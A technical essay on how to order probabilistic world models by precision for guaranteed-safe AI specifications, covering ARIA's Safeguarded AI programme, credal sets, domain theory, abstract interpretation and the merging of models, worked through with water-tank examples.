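# Ordering world models by precision for provably safe AI specifications

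## Why provably safe AI needs to compare world models

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of approaches to AI safety in which developers back their claims about a system with a mathematical guarantee rather than testing alone. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) named and defined the family. Every such guarantee has three parts. The world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. The safety specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces evidence that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. Ideally, this evidence is a proof that outsiders can check.

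One of their examples is screening for DNA synthesis. The world model relates molecular structures to disease. The specification requires the system to refuse any sequence that someone could use to make a pathogen or toxin, and the verifier must show for each sequence that the risk of a harmful application stays below a fixed bound. If biologists discover a new mechanism of virulence and revise the model, the old proof applies only to the old model. The developers can either prove everything again or show that the new model relates to the old one in a way that lets the proof carry over. The second option requires a precise way to compare the two models.

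In the formal definition, a world model is a function *m* : *S* × *A* → P(Δ(*O* × *S*)). It takes a state and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over the next state and what the system will observe. The model gives exact probabilities if the set has one member and leaves them partly open if it has more. A specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of a policy (the rule by which the system picks its actions) and a world model. The verifier computes or estimates that number, and the system qualifies if it falls in a permissible range.

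Dalrymple and colleagues also require the model to cover all potential future effects of the system and its environment that bear on the specification, "if feasible conservatively overapproximated". The modeller should therefore include everything that can happen and, if need be, some things that cannot. For example, nobody can write an accurate and readable model of a pedestrian, but a modeller can list a set of behaviours and require the verifier to check every one. One may still doubt whether any model can cover the real world in this way.

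Coarse models make specifications easier to state and proofs easier to find, but they are less accurate, so developers will often hold several models of the same thing at different levels of detail. Models that have been formally verified as "sound abstractions" of physical law rank near the top of the paper's scale of rigour. A footnote gives the condition for soundness. Let *f* be the detailed dynamics, *g* the coarse dynamics, and *a* the relation that links each detailed state to the coarse states that can represent it. Then *f* followed by *a* must be ⪯ *a* followed by *g*. This means that running the detailed system for one step and then coarsening the result must produce only outcomes that the coarse model allows when we coarsen first and then step. The footnote does not define ⪯, the ordering of models by precision, although the condition depends on it.

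### What ARIA asked for in 2024

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body, supports a programme on these lines with £59 million, according to its web page (ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*). Dalrymple launched the programme, and Nora Ammann now directs it. The April 2024 call for proposals (ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, 2024) offered up to £3.5 million in the first year for work on the mathematics of a language in which teams of people, and later AI systems, could write world models, specifications and proofs. Under the call's standard of correctness, a system description should define a class of probabilistic models, and for every model in the class, the probability of harm from deployment must stay within a limit that society has chosen.

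No item on ARIA's list of desiderata is an ordering by name. Several of them need one all the same.

World models should be able to combine stochasticity (known odds), nondeterminism (several possible behaviours and no odds) and partiality (outcomes that the model leaves undefined). A single probability distribution cannot represent nondeterminism, so modellers use sets of distributions, some of which are larger than others. ARIA called credal sets, which are convex sets of distributions, "an elegant baseline" for combining probability with nondeterminism. *Programme Discussion Report* (Dalrymple, 2024) summarised a workshop held a month earlier, where participants identified imprecise reachability probabilities (ranges for the chance that a system ends up in a given state) as the most critical feature of the systems to model. They also expected machine-learning systems to refine models and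 specifications that people had begun.

The language should also let users state and verify relations between models. ARIA listed exact simulation, "sound abstraction (behavioural containment)" and approximation within a bounded distance. Of these, containment is the one that orders models by precision. Distance cannot replace it, because distance is the same in both directions and its errors add up. If one model is within 0.01 of a second, and the second is within 0.01 of the original, the first may be off by 0.02.

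ARIA also wanted version control, which programmers use to track revisions to source code. It wanted small changes to a component to pass easily into the whole system and to "require only incremental changes" to the proof certificates for neural networks. This requires rules about which parts of a proof remain valid after which edits. Under the simplest such rule, which already uses the precision order, a bound on harm that holds for every model in a class still holds when new evidence shrinks the class.

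### What the 2026 thesis keeps and changes

The programme has since changed direction. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025), Dalrymple explained that ARIA had stopped selecting a team for the machine-learning strand because general-purpose models were improving so fast that many of the abilities the team would have developed were likely to arrive anyway. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme thesis of May 2026, Ammann moved the £18 million set aside for fine-tuning models into tooling for formal modelling and proof. The hope in the first thesis was to build consensus that powerful AI should reach the world only through verifiable "gatekeepers". Ammann judged timely international agreement on that less likely and redirected the programme towards the resilience of society, starting with cybersecurity. ARIA's *funding opportunities* page lists a £20 million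 call for security-critical software whose key properties are backed by machine-checked proofs and which must then withstand coordinated attack exercises.

Ammann retains the mathematical core of formal world models, checkable certificates and a framework that holds both Bayesian uncertainty, in which one can assign probabilities, and Knightian uncertainty, in which one cannot. Ammann is now more specific about the version control that is wanted. Agents should be able to branch and merge structured models, a failed merge should identify the violated constraint, and adding facts should not require rechecking the entire database. According to ARIA's *Funded projects* page, the theory teams are still meant to model application domains formally and "soundly over approximate" them.

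The turn to software makes part of the problem easier. In Dalrymple and colleagues' example of code translation, the world model consists of constraints on the program's inputs and an account of what an attacker can and cannot do, which is far less than a model of a city street. Formal verification used to take experts years, but proofs about software now take much less work. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company's model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

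When proofs are this easy to produce, redoing them after every change instead of comparing models may well be sensible for a software library. It is less attractive for a neural network that controls a power grid, where, as Ammann concedes, a closed-form proof of stability may be out of reach. A new proof also doesn't show whether the new model covers what the old one covered, and a modeller can always make a proof go through by dropping an awkward possibility. An ordering shows that the new model rules out something the old one allowed, which somebody then has to justify. Ammann expects that as proof search scales up, trust will concentrate in the specifications and the assumptions around them, which an ordering of models helps people to audit.

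### The terms

A very small world model is enough to illustrate the definitions. In *Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely* (2026), a robot travels along three points, and each attempt to move to the next point succeeds with a probability in the interval [0.6, 0.9], which is the model.

A *partial order* is a relation that holds between everything and itself, holds between a and c whenever it holds between a and b and between b and c, and never holds in both directions between two different things. Some pairs may not be related at all. For example, intervals can be ordered by precision, with each interval ranked above any wider one that contains it. Then [0.7, 0.8] ranks above [0.6, 0.9], but [0.6, 0.8] and [0.7, 0.9] are incomparable because neither contains the other.

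This ranking is the *information order*, in which more precise models rank higher. Model B *refines* model A when B rules out everything that A rules out. For sets of possibilities, the order is therefore reverse inclusion, so a set ranks above any larger set that contains it. *A domain-theoretic framework for conditional probability and Bayesian updating in programming* (2025) uses the intervals of the real line in this order as its standard example. The whole line is at the bottom because it represents knowing nothing about the number.

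An *upper bound* of several models is a model that refines each of them. The interval [0.72, 0.75] is an upper bound of [0.6, 0.8] and [0.7, 0.9].

The *least upper bound*, or merge, is the least committed of these upper bounds, the one that all the others refine. For [0.6, 0.8] and [0.7, 0.9], it is their overlap, [0.7, 0.8], which rules out everything that either model rules out and nothing more. The intervals [0.6, 0.7] and [0.8, 0.9] have no upper bound, because no number lies in both. The merge differs from the *join* used in static analysis, the automatic study of programs without running them. That join of [0.6, 0.8] and [0.7, 0.9] is [0.6, 0.9], an over-approximation of both that lies below them in the information order.

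An *over-approximation* is a description that includes every real possibility and perhaps some that cannot occur. If the robot only stops 3 or 7 metres from a door, "between 3 and 7 metres" is an over-approximation because it also includes distances such as 5 metres.

An analysis is *sound* if its claims hold for every behaviour of the thing it analyses. If a sound analysis shows that the robot stops between 3 and 7 metres from the door, then the robot never stops at a staircase 9 metres from the door. With a staircase at 5 metres, the same analysis raises a false alarm, but it is still sound. *Abstract Interpretation in Formal Argumentation* (2020) states that, in general, if an abstracted program has the property being checked, the concrete program is guaranteed to have it too.

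*Abstraction* maps detailed descriptions to coarse ones, and *concretization* maps a coarse description to everything it covers. If positions are measured in whole metres, abstraction takes the set {3, 7} to the interval [3, 7], and concretization takes that interval to the set {3, 4, 5, 6, 7}, which keeps both original positions and adds three.

Two such maps form a *Galois connection* if the abstraction of a set lies within a coarse description exactly when the set lies within that description's concretization. *Constructive Galois Connections* (2015) relates this condition to the existence of a most precise abstraction for each concrete property. With intervals of whole metres, the most precise abstraction of any finite set of positions is the interval from the smallest to the largest.

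*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) defines a *credal set* as a closed, convex set of probability measures. The modeller assumes that the set contains the true measure. A closed set includes its boundary, and a convex set includes every mixture of any two of its members. For one move of the robot, the credal set contains every distribution that gives success a probability from 0.6 to 0.9. The *upper probability* of an event is the highest probability that any member gives it, which here is 0.9 for success and 0.4 for failure. If the success probabilities of two moves can each take any value in this interval, independently of the other, the probability that both moves succeed ranges from 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

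*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) traces credal sets to the work of Isaac Levi in 1980 and Peter Walley in 1991. More recently, Edalat, Di Gianantonio and Farjudian (2026), in *A Domain-Theoretic Foundation for Imprecise Probability and Credal Sets*, put them in an information order by reverse inclusion, so that a single exact distribution is a maximal element, with nothing more precise above it. A world model might denote something other than a credal set, but this example shows that the ordering used for intervals also works for probability.

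### Where the two theories came from

The logician Dana Scott developed domain theory around 1970, partly with Christopher Strachey in Oxford, to give computer programs a mathematical meaning. One difficulty was recursion, in which a definition refers to the function it defines. For example, the factorial of 0 is 1, and the factorial of any larger *n* is *n* times the factorial of *n* − 1. Scott treated such a function as the limit of partial functions. For the factorial, the first partial function never returns a value. Substituting it into the right-hand side of the definition gives a function that returns a value only for 0, and substituting that one gives a function that returns values only for 0 and 1. Each function refines the one before, and the factorial is the least upper bound of them all. Scott then considered only functions that preserve the order and limits of this kind, now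 called Scott-continuous functions. This restriction also let him model the lambda calculus, a formal language in which a function can take itself as an argument. Such a model is impossible with arbitrary functions, because any set with more than one element has more functions from itself to itself than it has elements.

Abstract interpretation had more practical origins. *A Personal Historical Perspective on Abstract Interpretation* (Cousot, 2024) traces them to a 1973 summer school, where Radhia Cousot watched Edsger Dijkstra prove programs correct by inventing the necessary invariants, statements that stay true as the program runs. Patrick and Radhia Cousot set out the theory in their 1977 paper *Abstract interpretation*. The idea is to run a program on coarse stand-ins for its data to get some information about the real run. Their first illustration, borrowed from Michel Sintzoff, is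 the rule of signs. It shows that −1515 × 17 is negative, because a negative times a positive is negative, but it does not determine the sign of −1515 + 17. According to *Abstract Interpretation* (Cousot, 2023), the purpose was to prove static analysis algorithms correct. The theory also came with *widening*, an operator that forces an analysis to stop by jumping to a coarser description when exact computation would never end. *History of Abstract Interpretation* (Giacobazzi and Ranzato) describes the result as a universal method for designing static analyzers.

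Scott used the information order to approach an exact meaning through increasingly precise approximations, while the Cousots used less precise descriptions to get a trustworthy answer in finite time. Neither theory was about AI systems or their surroundings. Anyone using them to order world models must determine when two models can be merged, which safety proofs still hold when a model becomes more precise, and what working analyzers do when no best description exists.

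## Choosing what a world model denotes and which way the order points

Modellers write world models as programs, tables or equations, and two models that look nothing alike on the page may describe the same behaviour. An ordering therefore has to compare the models' *denotations*, the mathematical objects they stand for. The first design step is to choose the kind of object, because some kinds have no useful order.

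The running example is a water tank that ends the day dry, normal or overflowing. Model A puts the probability of overflow in [0.01, 0.05], and model A′ puts it in [0.02, 0.03]. Neither specifies how the remaining probability divides between dry and normal. Each describes one starting level and one pump setting. A full world model has such an entry for every state and action, and it refines another model if each of its entries refines the corresponding entry in the other model.

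### Candidate meanings

One candidate is a set of trajectories, here all the curves the water level may follow during the day. *Towards a Research Program on Compositional World-Modeling* (davidad and Lynch, 2023) describes this approach (davidad is Dalrymple's online name). A model of the rain and a model of the pump each permit a set of curves, and together they permit the intersection. Refinement is set inclusion. Trajectories also keep much detail. *Constructive Design of a Hierarchy of Semantics of a Transition System* (Cousot, 2002) starts from the complete runs of a system and derives the other standard meanings of programs from them by successive abstraction. A modeller who begins with runs can therefore move to a coarser meaning later and stay sound.

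But a set of curves assigns no probabilities, and neither do Cousot's transition systems. If even one permitted curve overflows, the model puts no limit on the probability of overflow, so it cannot express A. Adding probabilities also makes models harder to compose. When two probabilistic models share a variable, one has to condition on their agreeing about it and then renormalise, which davidad and Lynch identify as the difficulty. They conjectured that credal sets could make probabilistic models fit the trajectory style.

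Two different probability distributions over plain states are never comparable. For a distribution q to refine another distribution p, q would have to give every outcome at least as much probability as p does. Both add up to 1, so q cannot give more to one outcome without giving less to another, and the two would have to be equal. A modeller who changes the overflow probability from 0.03 to 0.031 has therefore replaced the model without refining it.

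Models can again be ordered by precision if their probabilities may add up to less than 1. Keimel and Plotkin (2016) work with such subprobabilities in *Mixed powerdomains for probability and nondeterminism*, where the missing part can represent a computation that never finishes. A tank model with 0.02 for dry, 0.90 for normal and 0.03 for overflow leaves 0.05 unassigned, which a later model can assign. For a safety bound, though, the modeller has to count the unassigned 0.05 as possible overflow, which amounts to using a set of distributions and gives a bound of 0.08.

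The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) also presents a philosophical argument for sets, using Daniel Ellsberg's urn, which holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and would also rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue". The first preference requires red to be more probable than blue and the second requires the reverse, so no single distribution fits both. A set of distributions that fixes red at 1/3 and lets blue range from 0 to 2/3 can account for both if people are averse to unknown odds. Al-Najjar and Weinstein instead attribute the preferences to a rule of thumb of suspecting that whoever offers a bet can manipulate the odds. A modeller can use a set without settling that dispute, because the set shows which odds in the urn are known and which are not.

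The third candidate is the credal set. Model A becomes the set of all distributions over the three outcomes that give overflow a probability from 0.01 to 0.05. This set has four corners, where overflow has probability 0.01 or 0.05 and the remaining probability goes entirely to dry or entirely to normal. A single distribution is a credal set with one member. A list of possible outcomes with no probabilities attached becomes the set of all distributions over that list. This suits cases like davidad and Lynch's chess opponent, where nobody has meaningful odds for the next move.

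The *lower expectation* of a quantity f is the smallest average that any distribution in the set gives it. If the set has finitely many corners, checking those is enough. If f is 1 on days without overflow and 0 otherwise, its lower expectation is 0.95 under A and 0.97 under A′. *Reversible Imprecise Markov Chains* (2025) states that a distribution belongs to a credal set K exactly when it gives every f an average at least as high as K's lower expectation. It follows that K′ lies inside K exactly when the lower expectation of every f is at least as high under K′ as under K. If K′ lies inside K, the minimum is taken over a smaller set, so it cannot be lower. Conversely, if the lower expectations under K′ are at least as high, every distribution in K′ gives each f an average at least as high as K's lower expectation, and therefore belongs to K. A more precise model therefore guarantees at least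 as high an average for every quantity.

Keimel and Plotkin give an algebraic reason not to combine odds and open choices the other way round, as a distribution over sets. Suppose that a storm makes the tank overflow with probability 0.03 and that otherwise an operator leaves it dry or normal. With sets of distributions, it makes no difference whether the operator decides after seeing that no storm has come or decides in advance what to do if none comes. Distributions over sets require the opposite law, in which an open choice distributes over a chance event. Together with the usual laws for chance and choice, that law removes all quantitative content, so that chances of 0.01 and 0.99 become equal. Avoiding this requires weakening one of the usual laws, and Keimel and Plotkin doubt that any satisfactory algebraic treatment exists.

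An *interval Markov decision process* is a table that gives, for every state and action, an interval for the probability of each next state. One row for the tank might be dry [0, 0.99], normal [0, 0.99] and overflow [0.01, 0.05], which is exactly A. Engineers can read such tables, and programs can compute with them. Each row denotes a credal set, but some credal sets can't be expressed as a row. If the modeller also knows that the tank runs dry as often as it overflows, the tightest intervals are [0.01, 0.05] for dry, [0.01, 0.05] for overflow and [0.90, 0.98] for normal. These intervals still allow 0.01 for dry and 0.05 for overflow, even though the modeller knows the two are equal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes more generally that lower and upper probabilities omit information that the set contains.

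Two different tables can also denote the same set. Widening the intervals for dry and normal in A's row to [0, 1] leaves the set unchanged, because overflow always has probability at least 0.01. A program that compared the tables cell by cell would wrongly report a loss of precision. It is better to treat intervals as a notation for some credal sets and define the order on the sets.

### What inframeasures add

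Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of decision-making for agents whose hypotheses cannot contain a full description of the world. It uses *inframeasures*, which are more general than credal sets. An inframeasure is a set of *a-measures*, each consisting of a probability distribution μ, a scale λ ≥ 0 and an offset b ≥ 0. The value of a payoff f under an a-measure is λE[f] + b, where E[f] is the average of f under μ. The value of f under an inframeasure is the lowest value under any of its a-measures.

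Equivalently, for finitely many outcomes, an inframeasure is a function ψ from payoffs to numbers with four properties:

- If a payoff rises, its value does not fall.
- A mixture of two payoffs is worth at least the same mixture of their values (ψ is concave).
- A change in the payoff changes the value by at most a fixed multiple of that change.
- A payoff of zero everywhere has a value of zero or more.

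Model A illustrates the second property. A payoff of 1 on dry days is worth 0 because A allows dry days to have probability 0. A payoff of 1 on normal days is also worth 0, for the same reason. Combining half of each payoff gives 0.5 on every day without overflow, which is worth 0.475. A credal set is the special case in which every scale is 1 and every offset is 0.

Offsets matter when evidence arrives. Suppose the payoff is 1 for a day without overflow, and A contains two distributions. The first assigns probability 0.50 to dry, 0.46 to normal and 0.04 to overflow. The second assigns 0 to dry, 0.95 to normal and 0.05 to overflow. In the morning the second is the worse case, with an expected payoff of 0.95 against 0.96 for the first. At noon the operator learns that the tank will not be dry. Ordinary conditioning doubles the first distribution's overflow probability to 0.08 and leaves the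 second's at 0.05. The first is now the worse case, so a plan that was best in the morning may no longer look best.

The update rule in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* moves the value of the excluded branch into the offset. For the first distribution, that value is 0.50. The overall values stay at 0.96 and 0.95, and the morning's plan remains the right one. However, 0.95 is still the value for the whole day, including dry outcomes that can no longer happen, so an operator who wants to know the risk of overflow from noon onwards needs the other calculation.

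Inframeasures also suit environments that respond to the system's policy, such as one where upstream farmers learn the pump's rule and release water accordingly. Robust Markov decision processes, which use sets of transition probabilities, typically assume that the environment does not react this way. The infra-Bayesian agent in the same paper had lower worst-case regret than conventional learning agents and chose the best strategy in Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about a predictor who anticipates the agent's choice. The experiments covered only decision problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state, which are much simpler than a power grid. Credal sets are enough for the tank and are a simpler starting point.

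### Three orders on sets

Domain theory has three standard ways to turn an order on single outcomes into an order on sets of outcomes. FOLDOC's *powerdomain*, an entry in an online dictionary of computing, defines them element by element. A set X lies below a set Y

- in the *upper* or Smyth order, if every element of Y has some element of X below it;
- in the *lower* or Hoare order, if every element of X has some element of Y above it;
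- in the *convex* or Plotkin order, if both conditions hold.

"Below" includes equality. Distributions over plain states are comparable only with themselves, so the definitions simplify for them. The upper order is reverse inclusion and ranks A′ above A. The lower order is inclusion and ranks A above A′. The convex order is equality, so it ranks neither model above the other.

The orders differ in who settles the open choices. *Plotkin's powerdomain and the hedgehog* (Goubault-Larrecq, 2021) pairs the upper order with demonic choice, the lower with angelic choice and the convex with erratic choice. A worst-case safety claim must hold under demonic choice. For example, the probability of overflow must be at most 0.05 whichever member of the set is the true one. Such a claim still holds when the set shrinks, so it carries over as one moves up the upper order. It does not carry over in the lower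 order, where a limit of 0.03 holds for A′ but fails for A, which that order places higher.

The lower order preserves claims that some member has a property. It fits a list of failures that testers have reproduced, where a longer list contains more information. The convex order preserves both these claims and claims that every member has a property, so it permits very little refinement. It lets a modeller replace "not yet determined" with "dry", but not delete a possibility that the model already lists.

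FOLDOC labels the Hoare order "Safety" and the Smyth order "Liveness", which may lead someone choosing by name to choose the wrong order. These labels come from program verification, where a safety property forbids bad results, so a program that never halts satisfies it by producing no result. The symbol ⊥ stands for an undetermined outcome, which lies below all others. In the Hoare order, {⊥, normal} is equivalent to {normal}, so the undetermined case is ignored. In the Smyth order, it is equivalent to {⊥}, which means knowing nothing. The Smyth order is the cautious choice for a world model, since an outcome that the modeller left undefined could be a flood.

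Reverse inclusion would put the empty set at the top, where every safety claim holds because there is nothing to check. Keimel and Plotkin exclude it, as do Edalat and colleagues in their domain of credal sets. The remaining models can still be false. If the real probability of overflow is 0.04, then A is correct and A′, which ranks higher, is wrong.

### Which way is up

A merge is more precise than the models that went into it, while a join in static analysis is less precise than its inputs. Both are least upper bounds, and Miné defines "lub or join" as a single notion in *Order Theory*, a set of course slides on static analysis. The results differ only because the two fields apply the definition to different orders. Static analysts usually put the larger set higher, so going up means allowing more.

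Inframeasures have the same ambiguity. Intersection is an infimum in their usual order, matching the logical "and", but a supremum in the information order. The vocabulary translates as follows.

| Sets of distributions | Information order | Inclusion order |
|---|---|---|
| The smaller of two nested sets | higher | lower |
| Intersection, if not empty | least upper bound (merge) | greatest lower bound (meet) |
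| Smallest credal set containing both | greatest lower bound | least upper bound (join) |
| All distributions | bottom | top |

If a second forecaster puts the tank's overflow probability in [0.04, 0.08], the merge with A is [0.04, 0.05] and the join is [0.01, 0.08]. Someone who trusts both forecasts wants the merge, if one exists. Someone who knows only that at least one of them is right has to use the join. They could get an unsound model if they call a software library's "least upper bound" without checking which order the library uses.

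Static analysis can involve two orders at once. Cousot separates the approximation order, which corresponds to logical implication, from the computational order, which defines the limit of a repeated calculation. Cousot (1996) also noted that the two may differ. Suppose an analyzer builds up the set of conditions that the tank can reach over several days, adding each one as it finds it: first {normal}, then {normal, dry}, then all three. Each step moves up the inclusion order and down the information order. An engineer who stopped the calculation after the second step would have a model in which the tank never overflows. A calculation that started with all three conditions and removed only those it had proved impossible would be safe to stop at any point.

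### Models with different states

Suppose a hydrologist splits overflow into minor and major floods. The new model has four outcomes and A has three, so neither set of distributions can contain the other. A map h from fine states to coarse states makes them comparable. It sends dry to dry, normal to normal, and both kinds of flood to overflow. It also turns a fine distribution into a coarse one by adding the probabilities of all fine states that map to the same coarse state. Applying h to every distribution in a set K′ gives the set h(K′), and K′ *refines* a set K of coarse distributions when h(K′) lies inside K.

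Let K′ give minor floods a probability in [0.015, 0.025] and major floods one in [0.001, 0.005], with no other restriction. Adding the lower bounds and the upper bounds gives [0.016, 0.030] for overflow. This interval lies inside [0.01, 0.05], so K′ refines A, but it does not refine A′, because 0.016 is below 0.02, even though both K′ and A′ cap the probability of overflow at 0.03. A modeller who cares only about an upper limit on the probability of overflow should therefore write [0, 0.03], so that a safer tank still counts as a refinement.

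Extra detail alone does not make a model more precise. If the hydrologist had put the probability of a minor flood in [0.02, 0.04] and that of a major one in [0.01, 0.03], the probability of overflow would range over [0.03, 0.07]. That model distinguishes more states than A but allows probabilities that A rules out.

The map h also gives the abstraction and concretization described earlier. Cousot constructs both from any function between two collections. The abstraction of a set is its image under the function, and the concretization of a set is everything the function sends into it. Here the collections contain distributions, and the function adds up probabilities.

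α(K′) = h(K′)

γ(K) = {p : h(p) belongs to K}

The maps α and γ form a Galois connection, because α(K′) ⊆ K and K′ ⊆ γ(K) both mean that h sends every member of K′ into K. Addition preserves mixtures and limits, so both maps turn credal sets into credal sets, and α(K′) is the most precise coarse model that covers K′. We can therefore test refinement at whichever level is easier to compute.

For the tank, γ(A) contains every distribution over the four outcomes in which the two flood probabilities add up to between 0.01 and 0.05. It doesn't restrict how that total is split, so a major flood may have any probability from 0 to 0.05. Abstracting γ(A) returns exactly A, but abstracting K′ and then concretizing the result loses information. The abstraction of K′ has overflow in [0.016, 0.030], so its concretization allows major floods a probability of up to 0.030, although K′ limits them to 0.005.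 If the specification caps the probability of major floods at 0.01, K′ satisfies it, but this can't be proved from the abstraction. Verifying that cap requires a model that distinguishes the two kinds of flood.

The same idea determines what ⪯ should mean in Dalrymple and colleagues' condition for a sound abstraction, which compares a step of the detailed system with a step of the coarse one. For sets of outcomes, ⪯ is inclusion. The more precise set is the smaller one, so ⪯ points the same way as in static analysis and opposite to the information order.

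Their condition also allows a relation instead of the function h, so one detailed state may have several coarse counterparts. For example, water exactly at the rim might count as normal or as overflow. One fine distribution then has many coarse images, one for each way of assigning the doubtful cases, and K must contain them all. If clear overflow has probability 0.04 and water at the rim has probability 0.02, the coarse probability of overflow can be anything from 0.04 to 0.06, and the model does not refine A.

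## Merging two models: when a least upper bound exists

Model A puts the probability that the tank overflows in [0.01, 0.05]. Suppose a second model puts it in [0.03, 0.10]. For credal sets, the merge of two models is their intersection, here [0.03, 0.05]. If the second model's interval were [0.08, 0.12], no probability would lie in both intervals, and the two models would have no merge.

### Merging by intersection

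A credal set refines both models exactly when it lies inside their intersection, which is closed and convex because both models are. If the intersection is nonempty, it is itself a credal set, and every other model that refines both also refines it, so it is the least upper bound. If the intersection is empty, no credal set lies inside both models, so they have no upper bound.

An order is *bounded complete* if every collection that has an upper bound also has a least upper bound. Edalat and colleagues use this property for compact sets of distributions. With finitely many outcomes, as in the tank example, "compact" means closed. The non-empty compact sets form a bounded complete domain under reverse inclusion, and the convex ones form a domain inside it. So the merge of two models exists if at least one distribution fits both. For the first pair of forecasts, any distribution with an overflow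 probability of 0.04 fits both.

Merging two models can give tighter bounds than taking the better of their two bounds on each outcome. Suppose one model's only constraint is that the tank is dry with probability at least 0.3, which allows overflow a probability of up to 0.7. Another model's only constraint is that the tank is normal with probability at least 0.6, which allows overflow a probability of up to 0.4. Together, these constraints leave at most 0.1 for overflow. A specification that caps the probability of overflow at 0.1 therefore holds for the merge, although it fails for each model separately.

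Cano, Moral and Verdegay-López (2013), in *Combination of Upper and Lower Probabilities*, apply the same rule to an urn. If one source puts the probability of drawing a red ball between 0.75 and 0.85 and another puts it between 0.8 and 0.9, it lies between 0.8 and 0.85. However, both sources must describe the same conditions. In an example adapted from theirs, the tank overflows with probability 0.01 on rainy days and 0.01 on days when the pump fails. When it rains and the pump fails on the same day, the tank may overflow every time, but intersecting the models would still give 0.01. Cano and colleagues accept this as a default when nothing else is known, but they count it as an extra assumption.

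### Several models at once

Three experts each give a different state of the tank ("dry", "normal" or "overflow") a probability of at least 0.4. Any two of them can be right, because their minimums add up to 0.8 and leave 0.2 for the remaining state. The minimums of all three add up to 1.2, so the three models conflict, but an engineer who compared them two at a time would not find the conflict.

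Intervals for a single probability do not have this problem, because if every two of them overlap, they all share a point. Helly's theorem generalizes this to finitely many convex sets of distributions over *n* outcomes, which have a common member if every *n* of them do. With three tank states, we would have to check every triple of models. This is impractical with hundreds of outcomes, but if linear inequalities define the sets, linear programming can test all the inequalities together. It either finds a distribution that satisfies them or shows that none exists.

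The order in which we combine models can also matter. Suppose one engineer believes the pump works and puts the probability of overflow in [0, 0.2], while another believes it is broken and puts the probability in [0.8, 1]. A third source puts it in [0.4, 0.6]. The smallest credal set that covers both engineers' models, their *convex hull*, is [0, 1]. Merging the third source with this hull gives [0.4, 0.6]. But if we first try to merge the third source with each engineer's model, both merges fail.

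A *lattice* is an order in which every two elements have a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound. Credal sets become a lattice if we add the empty set at the top. In a distributive lattice, both procedures would give the same answer, so this example shows that the lattice of credal sets is not distributive.

This happens because the hull adds mixtures. Cano and colleagues describe two urns, one with 99 red balls and 1 black, the other with 1 red and 99 black. If someone picks an urn at random, with unknown odds, and then draws a ball, the probability of red can be anything from 0.01 to 0.99, and the hull is the right model. If one urn is already on the table, the probability is either 0.01 or 0.99 and cannot be 0.5. Cano and colleagues always assume the random pick. A pump that is already either working or broken is more like the urn on the table.

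It is therefore better to merge first and take the hull last. The resulting model is never less precise, and it is sound if the third source and at least one of the engineers are right. However, the modeller has to keep the alternatives as separate cases for longer, and merging two lists of ten cases can produce a hundred.

### When the notation cannot express the merge

The merge of two credal sets may exist even if the modeller's notation can't express it. For example, the hydrologist's model from the previous section gives minor floods a probability in [0.015, 0.025] and major floods a probability in [0.001, 0.005]. It doesn't refine A′, which puts the total in [0.02, 0.03], but the two models can be merged by requiring the flood probabilities to add up to at least 0.02. This requirement doesn't change the interval for either type of flood, so a table of intervals would leave it out.

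A smaller example shows that a least upper bound may not exist among such tables. One model says that the probability of rain is 0.5, and another says that the probability of pump failure is 0.5. A model that refines both has to cover four combinations:

| | Pump fails | Pump works | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | *p* | 0.5 − *p* | 0.5 |
| No rain | 0.5 − *p* | *p* | 0.5 |
| Total | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

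The two models fix the row and column sums, but *p* can be anything from 0 to 0.5. The merge is the credal set of all distributions that meet these constraints.

Now suppose the modeller may write only one interval in each of the four cells. If the intervals allow both *p* = 0.1 and *p* = 0.2, they must also allow 0.2 for rain with a failed pump, 0.1 for no rain with a working pump, and 0.35 for each of the other two combinations. These four numbers add up to 1, but they give rain a probability of 0.55, so the table does not refine the first model. The same happens with any two values of *p*. A table of intervals can therefore refine both models only if it allows a single value of *p*. There are infinitely many such tables and none refines another, so none is least.

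The tightest table that covers the whole merge has [0, 0.5] in every cell. It is sound, but it allows rain to be certain, so it no longer refines either of the original models. Choosing *p* = 0.25 instead would assume that rain and pump failure are independent. If the tank overflows exactly when both happen, that assumption gives a risk of 0.25. The merge allows a risk of 0.5, which would be correct if every storm cut the power to the pump.

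Engineers who use *interval Markov chains* as specifications met the same difficulty. These chains are interval Markov decision processes without the choice of actions, and a system *implements* a chain if its exact probabilities fall within the chain's intervals. *New Results for Constraint Markov Chains* proves that interval chains are not closed under conjunction, the field's name for merging.

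The counterexample is a coffee machine. One specification requires at least 20% of the drinks served to be coffee, and the other requires at most 50% to be hot. A machine can meet both by serving hot coffee half of the time, some other hot drink half of the time, or no hot drinks. An interval chain that accepts all these machines must allow hot coffee and other hot drinks each to have any probability from 0 to 0.5. It then also accepts a machine that serves each of them 30% of the time, so 60% of its drinks are hot, above the 50% limit. The proof also covers chains that split one kind of drink over several states.

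Caillaud, Delahaye, Larsen and colleagues, in *Constraint Markov Chains* (2011), repaired this by allowing constraints on all the probabilities that leave a state, instead of a separate interval for each. Their merge has a state for every pair of states from the two chains. If *x* is the table of probabilities of moving to each new pair, the merged constraint is

φ(*x*) = φ₁(row sums of *x*) and φ₂(column sums of *x*),

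where φ₁ and φ₂ are the constraints of the two original chains. Applied to rain and the pump, this gives exactly the table above with *p* left free. Pedersen (2011), in *Specification theories for probabilistic systems*, includes the proof that the construction yields the greatest lower bound. In that order more precise specifications stand lower, so it is a least upper bound in the information order.

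Pedersen's example of an optical relay shows why the merge needs pairs of states. The customer wants the relay to enter high-power mode with probability at least 0.7. Because of thermal limits, the manufacturer can only build relays that enter low-power mode with probability at least 0.2. One relay that meets both conditions enters high-power mode with probability 0.8 and low-power mode with probability 0.3. These probabilities add up to more than 1 because the two parties define the modes differently, and a state with probability 0.1 counts as high power for the customer and low power for the manufacturer.

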